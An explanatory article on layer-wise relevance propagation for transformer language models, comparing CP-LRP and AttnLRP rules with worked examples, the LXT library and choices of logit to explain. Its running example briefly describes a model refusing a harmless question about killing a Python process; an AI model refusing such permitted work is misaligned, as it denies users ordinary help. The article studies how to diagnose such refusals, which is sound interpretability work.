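# Layer-wise relevance propagation in language models and its reliability for safety analysis

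## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It takes one number the network produced, such as a language model's score for a possible next word, and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share. The shares can be positive or negative, and they add up, at least approximately, to the original number. Researchers developed LRP for image classifiers in 2015 and later adapted it to language models, where each word of the prompt gets a share. Safety researchers use these shares to ask which words made a model refuse a request, or comply with one it should have refused.

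### From a prompt to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,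 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. For each token a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and passes the results through the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to 1. These are the attention weights $a_{ij}$. The head's output is then a weighted sum:

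$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, the learned matrix $W_V$ turns it into the value vector, and another learned matrix, $W_O$, maps the result back into the residual stream. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

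After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

### Four ways to ask which tokens mattered

Suppose someone types "How do I kill a Python process?" and the model begins its reply with "Sorry". Attribution means dividing the logit of "Sorry", a single number, among the prompt's roughly eight tokens according to what each contributed. Each token's contribution is hard to define because the tokens interact inside the model, and there is more than one defensible way to separate their effects.

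The method that takes the least computation is to estimate which input tokens mattered from the attention weights, which the model has already computed. A weight of 0.6 from the final position to "kill" suggests that "kill" mattered, but it measures only how much of a value vector the head took in, not how large that vector was or what later layers did with it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights are also not specific to any output, because they are the same whether one asks about the logit of "Sorry" or that of "Sure". They also ignore the feed-forward blocks, where models store much of their factual knowledge. *Attention rollout* combines the weights across layers but does not solve the problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that such scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

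Gradients come closer because they concern a particular logit. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding gives the rate at which the logit changes as each number in the embedding changes. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding and summing gives each token a score, $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, known as gradient times input. But the rate of change at a point can be a poor guide to how the model reached that point. A word may have pushed a neuron so far along its activation curve that the curve has gone flat. A small further change then does nothing, so the word scores near zero even though it put the neuron in that state. Gradients also tend to be noisy in deep networks. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that gradient methods explain the derivatives of the logit and cannot explain the logit itself.

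Another method is to remove a token and run the model again. The token's score is the drop in the logit, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$. Because this score measures the causal effect of removing the token, researchers also use it to check the other methods. However, it requires a separate run of the model for every token, and the result depends on what replaces the token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes masking a token from replacing it with plausible alternatives, and the two can give different scores. The method can also miss redundant tokens. If either of two words in a prompt would be enough to cause a refusal, removing one at a time may change the logit very little, so both words appear irrelevant.

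LRP works backwards through the activations from a single run, without changing the prompt, and calculates at each layer how much each input added to the sum that the next layer received. The resulting relevance scores describe that one run. The main thing to keep in mind when reading them is that they do not directly show what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### Where the method came from

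*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed LRP to show which pixels led a classifier to its decision, and tested it on handwritten digits and on a pretrained network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a translation system, a recurrent network with attention that predates the transformer. In one example, the system was translating a sentence about votes of confidence in Pakistan's senate and house, but it stopped early and left out the house. The attention weights correctly pointed at the missing word, but the relevance scores were more useful for diagnosing the error because they showed that the end-of-sentence marker and the already written word "senate" dominated the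 decision to stop. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) then used LRP to rank the attention heads of a translation transformer. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) extended the propagation rules to the transformer's attention layers and measured how much of each predicted word came from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far. Giving the model a random opening for its translation made the source's share fall steeply, even when the opening was a single token.

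### Conservation and the ε-rule

A comparison of shares like that one makes sense only if the shares belong to a fixed total. Bach and colleagues built this in as the defining constraint of the method. Write $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of unit $i$ at layer $l$, and $f(x)$ for the explained score, the number from which propagation starts. Conservation then requires

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

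so that relevance neither appears nor disappears between layers. At the bottom, each token's score is the sum of the relevances of all the numbers in its embedding. If the explained logit is 12 and one token receives 3, that token accounts for a quarter of it.

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide relevance among a neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1. The inputs contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, so the output is 5. If the relevance to be shared is also 5, dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives about 4.29 and 0.71. These shares add up to 5, but the second input appears to have supported an output that it reduced. Bach and colleagues use this kind of rule as a counterexample to show that a decomposition can satisfy conservation and still be misleading.

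Their preferred rule keeps the signs. Each input receives the fraction of the relevance that its contribution makes up of the sum: 6/5 of 5 for the first input, which is 6, and −1/5 of 5 for the second, which is −1. The two still add up to 5. Had the neuron received a relevance of 10 from the layer above, the shares would have been 12 and −2. With a small constant ε added for stability, this is the ε-rule, the basic rule of LRP:

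$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Input $i$ receives a share of the relevance of every neuron $j$ that it feeds. The numerator is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$, including the bias $b_j$ if the layer has one. The sign term gives ε the same sign as $z_j$, so ε always moves the denominator away from zero. If a neuron then applies a non-linear function to its sum, the relevance passes through unchanged because the function has only one input. Attention, softmax and normalisation do not fit this pattern and need their own rules.

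For the neuron in the example, gradient times input also gives 6 and −1. The two methods agree on linear operations but differ on non-linear ones. Arras and colleagues use this overlap in their software, which computes LRP as gradient times input with a modified gradient at a few non-linear steps.

The constant ε limits the scores that result when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 1 to pass down. Their sum is 0.1, so the plain proportional rule assigns 10/0.1 = 100 to the first input and −99 to the second. These scores still sum to 1, as conservation requires, but they could outweigh all the other scores in the layer even though the neuron is of minor importance. Setting ε to 0.1 doubles the denominator, and the scores become 50 and −49.5. They sum to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance, and each score is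 still about fifty times the relevance the neuron received. A larger ε would shrink the scores further but absorb more relevance, approaching all of it as ε grows. Developers therefore choose a value that is tiny compared with ordinary sums, where it absorbs almost no relevance, and accept that a few near-cancelling neurons will remain noisy.

Biases absorb relevance too. If the first example had a bias of 1, its output would rise to 6. With a relevance of 6, the inputs would still get 6 and −1, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. The token scores therefore sum exactly to the logit only when the model has no biases. The bias's share can be assigned to an extra, always-on input, as Achtibat and colleagues do, or spread over the real inputs. Llama and several other recent model families leave biases out of most layers, which makes relevance easier to account for.

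### What a negative score means

A positive score means that, according to LRP, the token raised the explained score, and a negative one means that it lowered it. For example, Bach and colleagues showed a network a handwritten 2 and propagated the score for the class "6". The lower part of the digit, where a 2 and a 6 look alike, received strongly positive relevance. The upper part, which has an arc that no 6 has, received enough negative relevance to make the total negative. This arc was the network's main evidence against a 6. Likewise, LRP counts a token with a large negative score for "Sorry" as evidence against saying "Sorry", and an analyst who discards negative scores would miss it.

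Signs can flip as relevance is passed back through the layers. If the neuron in the first example had a relevance of −5 instead of 5, because it worked against the explained score, its inputs would receive −6 and 1. The second input gets a positive score because it weakened a neuron that was lowering the explained score. A token's final score is the sum of many such paths, so a small score can mean either that the token had little effect or that it had large effects in both directions that cancelled. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017), which applied LRP to text classifiers, describes a word without relevance for or against a decision as rather uninvolved in it, which covers only the first case.

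Evidence also suggests that the sign of a relevance score is a weak guide by itself. Arras, Puri and colleagues explained why models preferred a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse, in sentences where the grammatical subject determines the verb's form. One of their measures assumed that the subject should score above zero and every other word at or below it. On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, scores from AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also sends relevance through the attention weights, matched that assumption for 38 per cent of tokens, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. Subjects make up a small part of a sentence, so most of the other words must have had positive scores. The researchers attribute this to the assumption, not the method, and they are probably right, because words around the subject can help a model find it. Still, treating every positive token as a cause of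 the output would count far too many tokens as causes.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov avoided the question by using a variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, after finding no reasonable pattern in heatmaps that included negative ones. This may suit a study of how much a translation relies on its source, but it suits a study of refusals less well, because the words that make a refusal less likely are often as interesting as those that make it more likely.

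### Why safety analysts want token scores

LRP is attractive partly because it needs few passes through the model. A forward pass records the activations and a backward pass distributes the relevance, while a memory-saving version adds a second forward pass. The number of passes stays the same however long the prompt is. Removing tokens one at a time from a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 forward passes, which is hard to do for each of thousands of refusals. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) chose AttnLRP to study long prompts partly for its speed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used the same method to trace failures on benchmarks that include mathematics and instruction following.

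Token scores can also be read directly, because each one is attached to a word in the input. Many other interpretability tools return a neuron or a direction in the model's activations, and someone then has to work out what it represents. If most of the relevance for "Sorry" falls on "kill", the analyst has a specific hypothesis about why the model refused a harmless question, and can test it by changing "kill" to "stop" and running the model again.

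## How relevance passes through a transformer

The ε-rule works for a neuron that adds up its inputs with fixed weights. A transformer also divides vectors by their own size, turns lists of numbers into attention weights, and multiplies those weights by values that depend on the same prompt. Researchers mainly use two sets of rules for these steps. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proposed the rules now called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, which treat the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys that produced them. The two sets of rules agree on most of the network and differ wherever it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the prompt.

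In most current language models, one transformer block computes

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here $x$ stands for the residual-stream vectors that enter the transformer block and $y$ for those that leave it. Relevance passes backward from $y$ through the feed-forward sublayer and then the attention sublayer to $x$, which is also the output of the block below.

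### Additions, linear layers and activation functions

Each number in $y$ is the sum of a number from $h$ and a number from the feed-forward block. LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, applies the ε-rule to this sum. If $h$ supplied 4, the feed-forward block supplied 1 and the relevance is 5, then $h$ receives 4 and the block receives 1. The share of $h$ stays in the residual stream. The block's share travels back through the block to its input, which is also $h$, and is added to the share already there.

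Inside the feed-forward block, relevance passes through a matrix, an activation function and another matrix. Achtibat and colleagues apply the ε-rule to every linear layer in a language model, including these two matrices, the ones that produce queries, keys and values, and the one that turns the final vector into logits. In image transformers, the ε-rule produced noisy heatmaps, so they switched many layers to the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. They did not see this noise in language models.

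The identity rule, which passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, can give a very different result from an ordinary gradient. GELU, a common activation function, turns an input of −1 into about −0.16. If the network adds this output directly to the score being explained, the identity rule gives the neuron a relevance of −0.16, which is the amount it added. The slope of GELU at −1 is about −0.08, so gradient times input gives (−0.08) × (−1) = 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Arras and colleagues point out that early transformer implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, used ordinary gradients in the feed-forward blocks instead of this rule. Early results for CP-LRP therefore come from a slightly different method than later ones.

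### Normalisation layers

Before each block processes the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales the vector at every position to a standard size. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides each number by the root mean square of the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, then divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting a mean and multiplying by learned constants are linear steps, so the ε-rule covers them. The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on every number in the vector.

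Take a vector with the two numbers 1 and 7. Its root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns 0.2 and 1.4. Suppose the explained score is their sum, 1.6. Gradient times input gives the two numbers about 0.17 and −0.17, which add up to zero, and the 7 that supplied most of the score comes out negative. The total is zero because doubling both inputs would leave the output the same, so the gradient in that direction vanishes. Ali and colleagues proved the general result for LayerNorm:

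$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

The ε in this formula is a small constant inside the normalisation layer, separate from the ε of the propagation rule. When this constant has a typical value of $10^{-6}$ and the variance is 1, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the layer. Achtibat and colleagues understate this effect when they describe it as a bias term that absorbs 99 per cent of the relevance.

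CP-LRP and AttnLRP both solve the problem by treating the divisor as a constant. In the example, the layer then divides by 5, and the two numbers keep their relevances of 0.2 and 1.4. Ali and colleagues introduced this as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by approximating the layer around the zero vector, where each output depends only on its own input. That derivation is not very convincing by itself, because real activations are far from zero. A better reason to accept the rule is that it preserves total relevance and credits each number with what it passed on. However, it ignores the fact that a large number in one coordinate shrinks all the others.

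The choice of propagation rule matters a great deal. When Ali and colleagues tested their normalisation and attention rules separately, most of the improvement over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule. With both rules, they found that the input scores summed to nearly the model's output, with small gaps that they attribute to biases. With plain gradient times input, the sums for a model that recognised handwritten digits were almost anticorrelated with the output.

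### Attention weights and values

Going backwards through the attention block, relevance first passes through the output matrix $W_O$ by the ε-rule. It then reaches the weighted sum of values, where CP-LRP and AttnLRP part. Consider a single number in the output of one head that attends to two tokens. The attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the values are 2 and 7, and the output is

$$o = 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 7 = 1.6 + 1.4 = 3$$

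Suppose the relevance of this output is also 3. CP-LRP treats the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2 as fixed weights in a linear layer, and the ε-rule assigns relevance of 1.6 and 1.4 to the two values. The attention weights receive none, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues note that researchers had already used this rule for gates in recurrent networks, assigning all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

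AttnLRP treats each weight as an input in its own right. It first divides the relevance between the two products, 1.6 and 1.4, and then divides each product's relevance equally between its two factors. The values receive 0.8 and 0.7, and the weights also receive 0.8 and 0.7. In general, for attention weight $a_j$ and value vector $v_j$ with components $v_{jp}$, the weight receives

$$R(a_j) = \sum_p \frac{a_j\, v_{jp}}{2\,o_p + \varepsilon}\, R(o_p)$$

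The 2 in the denominator keeps the total relevance at 3. Without it, the ε-rule would assign 3 to the values and another 3 to the weights.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It gives each participant the average of what it adds over every order in which the participants could join. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so the factor that joins first adds nothing and the one that joins last adds everything, which averages to half each. This argument is sound for two factors, but with three or more the shares depend on how one groups the multiplication.

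The difference matters when one part of a prompt determines which other part the model attends to. Achtibat and colleagues gave Llama 2-7b a passage about Mount Everest and asked how high the climbers got in 1922. To answer, the model has to use "1922" in the question to find the right height in the passage. CP-LRP can credit the height that the model copied, but it can credit "1922" only for information carried by its value vectors, not for directing attention to that height. In their heatmaps, AttnLRP marked the correct height most strongly, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the start-of-text token and marked unrelated words such as "attracts". This is a single example, and a heatmap that looks sensible may still misrepresent the model.

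### The softmax and the query-key product

Under AttnLRP, the relevance of the attention weights continues to the raw attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. Write $s_i$ for the raw score of token $i$. The rule is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

Achtibat and colleagues derive a relevance rule for the softmax by approximating it as a linear function around the current attention scores. Any relevance not assigned to the scores goes to a bias term.

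In the example, raw scores of ln 4 (about 1.39) and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The weights have relevances of 0.8 and 0.7, which sum to 1.5, so the rule gives

$$R(s_1) = 1.39 \times (0.8 - 0.8 \times 1.5) \approx -0.55, \qquad R(s_2) = 0 \times (0.7 - 0.2 \times 1.5) = 0$$

The negative sign reflects that attention to the first token, with a value of 2, takes weight away from the second token, with a value of 7, and so lowers the output. CP-LRP leaves this effect out and gives the first token a positive relevance of 1.6.

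The zero for the second token is less trustworthy. Raising its raw score would raise the output, yet it receives no relevance because its score happens to be zero. Now add 1 to both raw scores. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights remain 0.8 and 0.2 and the output remains 3. But the rule now gives

$$R(s_1) = 2.39 \times (-0.4) \approx -0.95, \qquad R(s_2) = 1 \times 0.4 = 0.40$$

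The total is still −0.55, but it is divided differently between the tokens, and one token's relevance has gone from zero to clearly positive. AttnLRP's softmax rule therefore depends on something that has no effect on what the head computes. This could happen in a real model. Leaving position encodings aside, if the keys of all tokens share a component, that component adds the same amount to every raw score for a given query. The addition doesn't change the softmax output, but it changes the relevance that reaches each token, unless the shared component comes from a bias in the key layer. In that case, the ε-rule assigns the extra relevance to the bias.

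Each raw score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant. AttnLRP uses the same product rule here as for attention weights and values, so half of each score's relevance goes to the query and half to the key. In the original example, the −0.55 splits into about −0.28 for the attending position and −0.28 for the token it attends to. The ε-rule then propagates the relevance of queries, keys and values through their matrices to the normalised vectors. This relevance passes through the normalisation layer and is added to the share that stayed in the residual stream.

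### Should the softmax absorb relevance?

In this example, the head starts with a relevance of 3, but AttnLRP passes only about 0.95 of it to the tokens. The values receive 1.5 and the raw scores −0.55. The softmax's bias term absorbs the other 2.05, which is more than the 1.5 that the attention weights received. With CP-LRP, the tokens receive all 3.

Ali and colleagues argue for keeping it. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient times input changes the total in an attention head by an amount that depends on how the raw scores vary together with the values:

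$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The left side contains the relevances of the tokens that supply keys and values ($x_i$) and of those that supply queries ($x'_j$). The right side contains the relevances of the head's outputs, plus a covariance between raw scores $q$ and inputs $x$ under the attention weights. In the example, the covariance is about −1.11, so gradient times input would turn 3 into 3 − 2.22 = 0.78. Because the discrepancy varies by head, some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little. Treating the attention weights as constants removes the covariance term.

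Achtibat and colleagues reply that strict conservation is wrong for a softmax. If the raw scores of $N$ tokens are all zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of $1/N$. That part of the output does not come from the scores, so some relevance should go to a bias term, as it does in a linear layer with a bias. They count the relevance assigned to the bias term as preserved.

Relevances can become extremely large when a method sends relevance through the softmax and conserves it. Earlier methods either passed the relevance of each weight straight to its raw score or spread the bias term evenly over the scores. In the example, passing it straight through would give the second raw score a relevance of 0.7 although the score itself is zero. The next step divides by that score, and only the tiny constant ε prevents a division by zero. On the Everest passage, both approaches produced relevances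 as large as $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids the problem because its rule multiplies by the raw score, so a score of zero always gets zero relevance.

The instability is a good argument against those earlier methods, but not against CP-LRP, which does not propagate relevance through the softmax. The argument from $1/N$ is sound, but it does not determine how large the bias term should be. In the example, the straight-line approximation has bias terms of about 0.58 and 0.42, not 0.5 and 0.5, because they also include the approximation error. AttnLRP therefore removes some relevance only because a straight line fits the softmax poorly.

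When a head attends almost entirely to one token, the gradient of the softmax is close to zero and its rule returns almost no relevance. The bias term then absorbs the half of the relevance that went to the attention weights, while the value path keeps the other half. A path through three such heads retains an eighth of its relevance under AttnLRP and all of it under CP-LRP. Information that passes through many attention layers can therefore look less important than information that stays in the residual stream. For the same reason, an AttnLRP score of 3 for a logit of 12 does not represent exactly a quarter of the logit.

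CP-LRP is easier to interpret, since it shows which tokens supplied the content, given where the model attended. AttnLRP also helps explain why the model attended there, which is often what a safety analyst wants to know, but its relevance scores for that part depend on arbitrary features of the raw attention scores. In experiments, Arras and colleagues found AttnLRP better on BERT and Llama 3 and CP-LRP better on GPT-2, and they could not explain why.

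### Gated feed-forward layers and expert routing

The same disagreement arises in the feed-forward blocks of newer models. Llama 2 and Mixtral use gated layers, which compute two sets of numbers from the same vector, apply an activation function to one set, and multiply the sets together:

$$\text{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x$$

The first factor acts as a gate that controls how much of the second passes through. If the gate is 0.5 and the second factor is 6, their product is 3, and AttnLRP gives 1.5 to each. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by analogy for their comparison, treating the gate as a constant and giving all 3 to the second factor. The two branches receive the same vector but can respond to different information in it. If "kill" opens a gate and the rest of the sentence determines the second factor, this version of CP-LRP assigns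 relevance only to the rest of the sentence. AttnLRP loses no relevance here, unlike in attention, because the identity rule passes all of the gate's relevance back through the activation function.

Mixture-of-experts models add another multiplication. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores the experts for each token, keeps the few with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with a softmax. The layer then multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between each expert's output and its routing weight, and sends the routing weight's share back through the softmax rule. The extended CP-LRP treats the routing weights as constants. The routing rule appears to matter. On Mixtral 8x7b, adding it raised the share of questions for which the top-scoring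 token lay in the correct answer from 78 to 96 per cent. Under either method, an expert that the router did not choose receives no relevance, so the relevance scores cannot be used to find which words led to its exclusion.

### The rules as modified gradients

These rules look as though they need special software for every layer, but they all amount to gradient times input with some of the gradients changed. To see why, suppose that every output $z_j$ of a linear layer has a relevance equal to its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_j g_j$. The chain rule gives each input the gradient $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$. Multiplying by the input gives

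$$x_i g_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\, g_j = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

which is the ε-rule with ε set to zero. The explained score itself has a gradient of 1, so its relevance equals its value. As long as each non-linear step also preserves the relationship, one can run an ordinary backward pass and multiply by the activations at the end.

Ali and colleagues used this approach for attention and normalisation, and Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved that every rule has an equivalent of this kind. The trick is to rewrite a step so that its output stays the same but the software treats part of the calculation as a constant. For a product of $a$ and $b$, they replace $ab$ with

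$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value is still $ab$, but each factor now receives half of its usual gradient and therefore half of the relevance.

| Step | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or residual addition | None | None |
| Activation function | Use output divided by input in place of the slope | Same |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Treat the divisor as a constant | Same |
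| Attention weights times values | Treat the weights as constants | Halve the gradient of both |
| Softmax in attention | No gradient arrives | None |
| Query times key | No gradient arrives | Halve the gradient of both |
| Gate times linear branch | Treat the gate as a constant | Halve the gradient of both |
| Routing weight times expert output | Treat the weight as a constant | Halve the gradient of both |

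As the softmax row shows, AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is plain gradient times input. Inside an attention head, AttnLRP therefore differs from gradient times input only in scale. It halves relevance at each product, so the value path, which passes through one product, is halved, and the query and key paths, which pass through two, are quartered. In the example, gradient times input gives the values a total of 3 and the queries and keys about −1.11 each. Half of 3 plus a quarter of −2.22 is about 0.95, the same total as before. AttnLRP therefore reduces the effect of the covariance that Ali and colleagues objected to in attention, but does not remove the covariance itself. It differs more from ordinary gradients in the normalisation layers and activation functions.

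The gradient form also makes the calculation more stable because, unlike the explicit ε-rule, it doesn't divide by each neuron's total in the linear layers. It therefore doesn't require choosing a value for ε.

### The LXT library

LXT offers both the explicit form, which calculates relevance directly at every step, and the faster gradient form. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* describes the explicit form as useful for understanding the method and for debugging. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* recommends the gradient form for ordinary use. Arras and colleagues found their own implementation of the gradient form 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT's explicit form on a BERT model and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

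LXT's *Quickstart* shows the procedure for a Llama model. The user runs a command that replaces the model's non-linear functions with the rewritten ones without changing its predictions. The user then runs the model on the prompt's embeddings, picks a logit and starts a backward pass from it. Gradient times input at the embeddings gives each token's relevance. The default method is AttnLRP. For GPT-2, the tutorial also offers a setting that switches to CP-LRP, because of the results from Arras and colleagues.

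The same multiplication works at any layer. In an example from LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, a small Llama-type model continues the sentence "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my" with "dogs". In the early layers, the relevance in the residual stream lies partly on the start-of-text token, on "cats" and on the earlier "dogs". In the later layers, nearly all of it lies on the last word, "my". Relevance has to end up there because the model calculates the logit from the vector at the last position. The library's developers take the shift as a sign that the model has settled on its prediction and no longer needs the other tokens, which may also be true. The plot rescales each layer to its own largest value, so it cannot show whether one layer holds more relevance than another.

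The library's developers list Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2 as supported, but warn that scores for Qwen 3 are skewed towards the first token. An analyst unaware of this could mistake a flaw in the method for a fact about the model. The developers also state that LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, which a company would need to consider before running it on its own products.

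### Time and memory

Relevance propagation is faster than removing tokens one at a time, but it uses more memory. The software can discard activations as it goes when it removes tokens, but a backward pass needs the activations of every layer. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by saving the activations at only some layers and recalculating the rest during the backward pass, which adds a second forward pass. According to Achtibat and colleagues, memory use with checkpointing grows with the square root of the number of layers, while removing tokens uses a constant amount.

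LRP can need too much memory to run on large models. Achtibat and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on four 40-gigabyte GPUs with a full prompt of 4,096 tokens. Methods that perturb the input fit in memory, but LRP did not, even with checkpointing. They used the explicit form of LRP, which had to store the attention weights, and the number of these weights grows with the square of the prompt's length. The gradient form only has to rescale the gradients of queries, keys and values, so in principle it can use faster attention code that never stores the full set of weights.

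Removing tokens also takes much less compute when the analyst needs only a few scores. Testing five suspected words takes only five extra runs, which can run in parallel. LRP is most useful when the analyst doesn't yet know which of several thousand tokens to suspect.

### Which version current work uses

AttnLRP has become the usual choice for recent language models. The 2026 studies of long prompts and benchmark failures mentioned earlier both used it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, May 2026) also used it, for models that answer questions about images and sounds. That paper applies the AttnLRP rules for linear layers, softmax, attention and normalisation unchanged.

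Allouche and Keshet use the scores in a new way. They found that models often gave wrong answers when little relevance fell on the image or sound and most fell on the text. They therefore adjust the model's keys and values at each step of writing an answer, to move relevance towards the image or sound while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. On a test that asks whether certain objects appear in a photograph, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from about 80 to 88 per cent. The improvement suggests that AttnLRP scores carry usable information about how much a model relies on an image, although it does not show that each token's score is right.

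Leaving out the bias term does not preserve conservation in the worked example, although Allouche and Keshet also write that it does. In the example, 1.5 units of relevance enter the softmax and −0.55 come out. The total is preserved only if one counts the bias term's share, which never reaches a token.

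## Choosing the score to explain and reading the result

Relevance propagation explains a single number, so an analyst who wants to know why a model refused first has to choose a number to represent the whole response. This choice can change which words of the prompt appear responsible, and the heat map looks equally convincing whether the choice was good or bad.

### The logit of a single word

The simplest choice is the logit of the refusal's first word. The LXT tutorials pick the largest logit at the last position and propagate from there. This works reasonably well if the reply begins with "Sorry". But many refusals begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and so do many helpful answers. Relevance scores computed from the logit for "I" are then little help in explaining why the model refused.

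A logit also means little by itself because, as with raw attention scores, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. A prompt word that raised every logit by 3 would get a positive score for "Sorry" without making "Sorry" any more likely.

### Comparing refusal with compliance

Analysts can avoid this problem by explaining the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure". Researchers call this a contrastive explanation. In their study of verbs, Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form.

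Suppose a prompt contains the words "please" and "kill". For the refusal logit, LRP gives "please" a relevance score of 4 and "kill" a score of 5, so both seem to have caused the refusal. For the compliance logit, it gives them 4 and 2. Subtracting the compliance scores from the refusal scores leaves 0 for "please" and 3 for "kill". According to LRP, "please" raised both logits equally, while "kill" raised the refusal logit more.

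Subtraction works because LRP is linear in the starting relevance. Each rule multiplies the incoming relevance by factors that depend only on the activations from the forward pass, which is the same for both logits. The analyst can therefore subtract one logit from the other and run a single backward pass from the result.

The order of steps matters, however. Plotting software usually divides each heat map by its largest score. If 5 and 4 are the largest scores in the two maps, normalising before subtracting gives a different answer:

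| Token | Refusal logit | Compliance logit | Difference | Difference after normalising each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| kill | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

"Please" now appears to favour compliance, which is purely a result of the rescaling.

The result also depends on which alternative the output is compared with. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Amanda was respected by some". The word "some" explains why a model would continue with "waitresses" rather than "waitress", but "respected" explains why it would choose "waitress" over "pictures". Similarly, comparing "Sorry" with "Sure" may highlight the word "kill", while comparing "Sorry" with the French "Désolé" would mostly reflect that the prompt is in English.

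### Log-probabilities

An analyst who doesn't want to choose an alternative can explain the log-probability of the refusal word, which compares it with the whole vocabulary:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the chosen word, and the sum runs over all words. In the gradient form of LRP, the backward pass then starts with a gradient of $1 - p_y$ at the chosen word's logit and $-p_k$ at the logit of every other word $k$.

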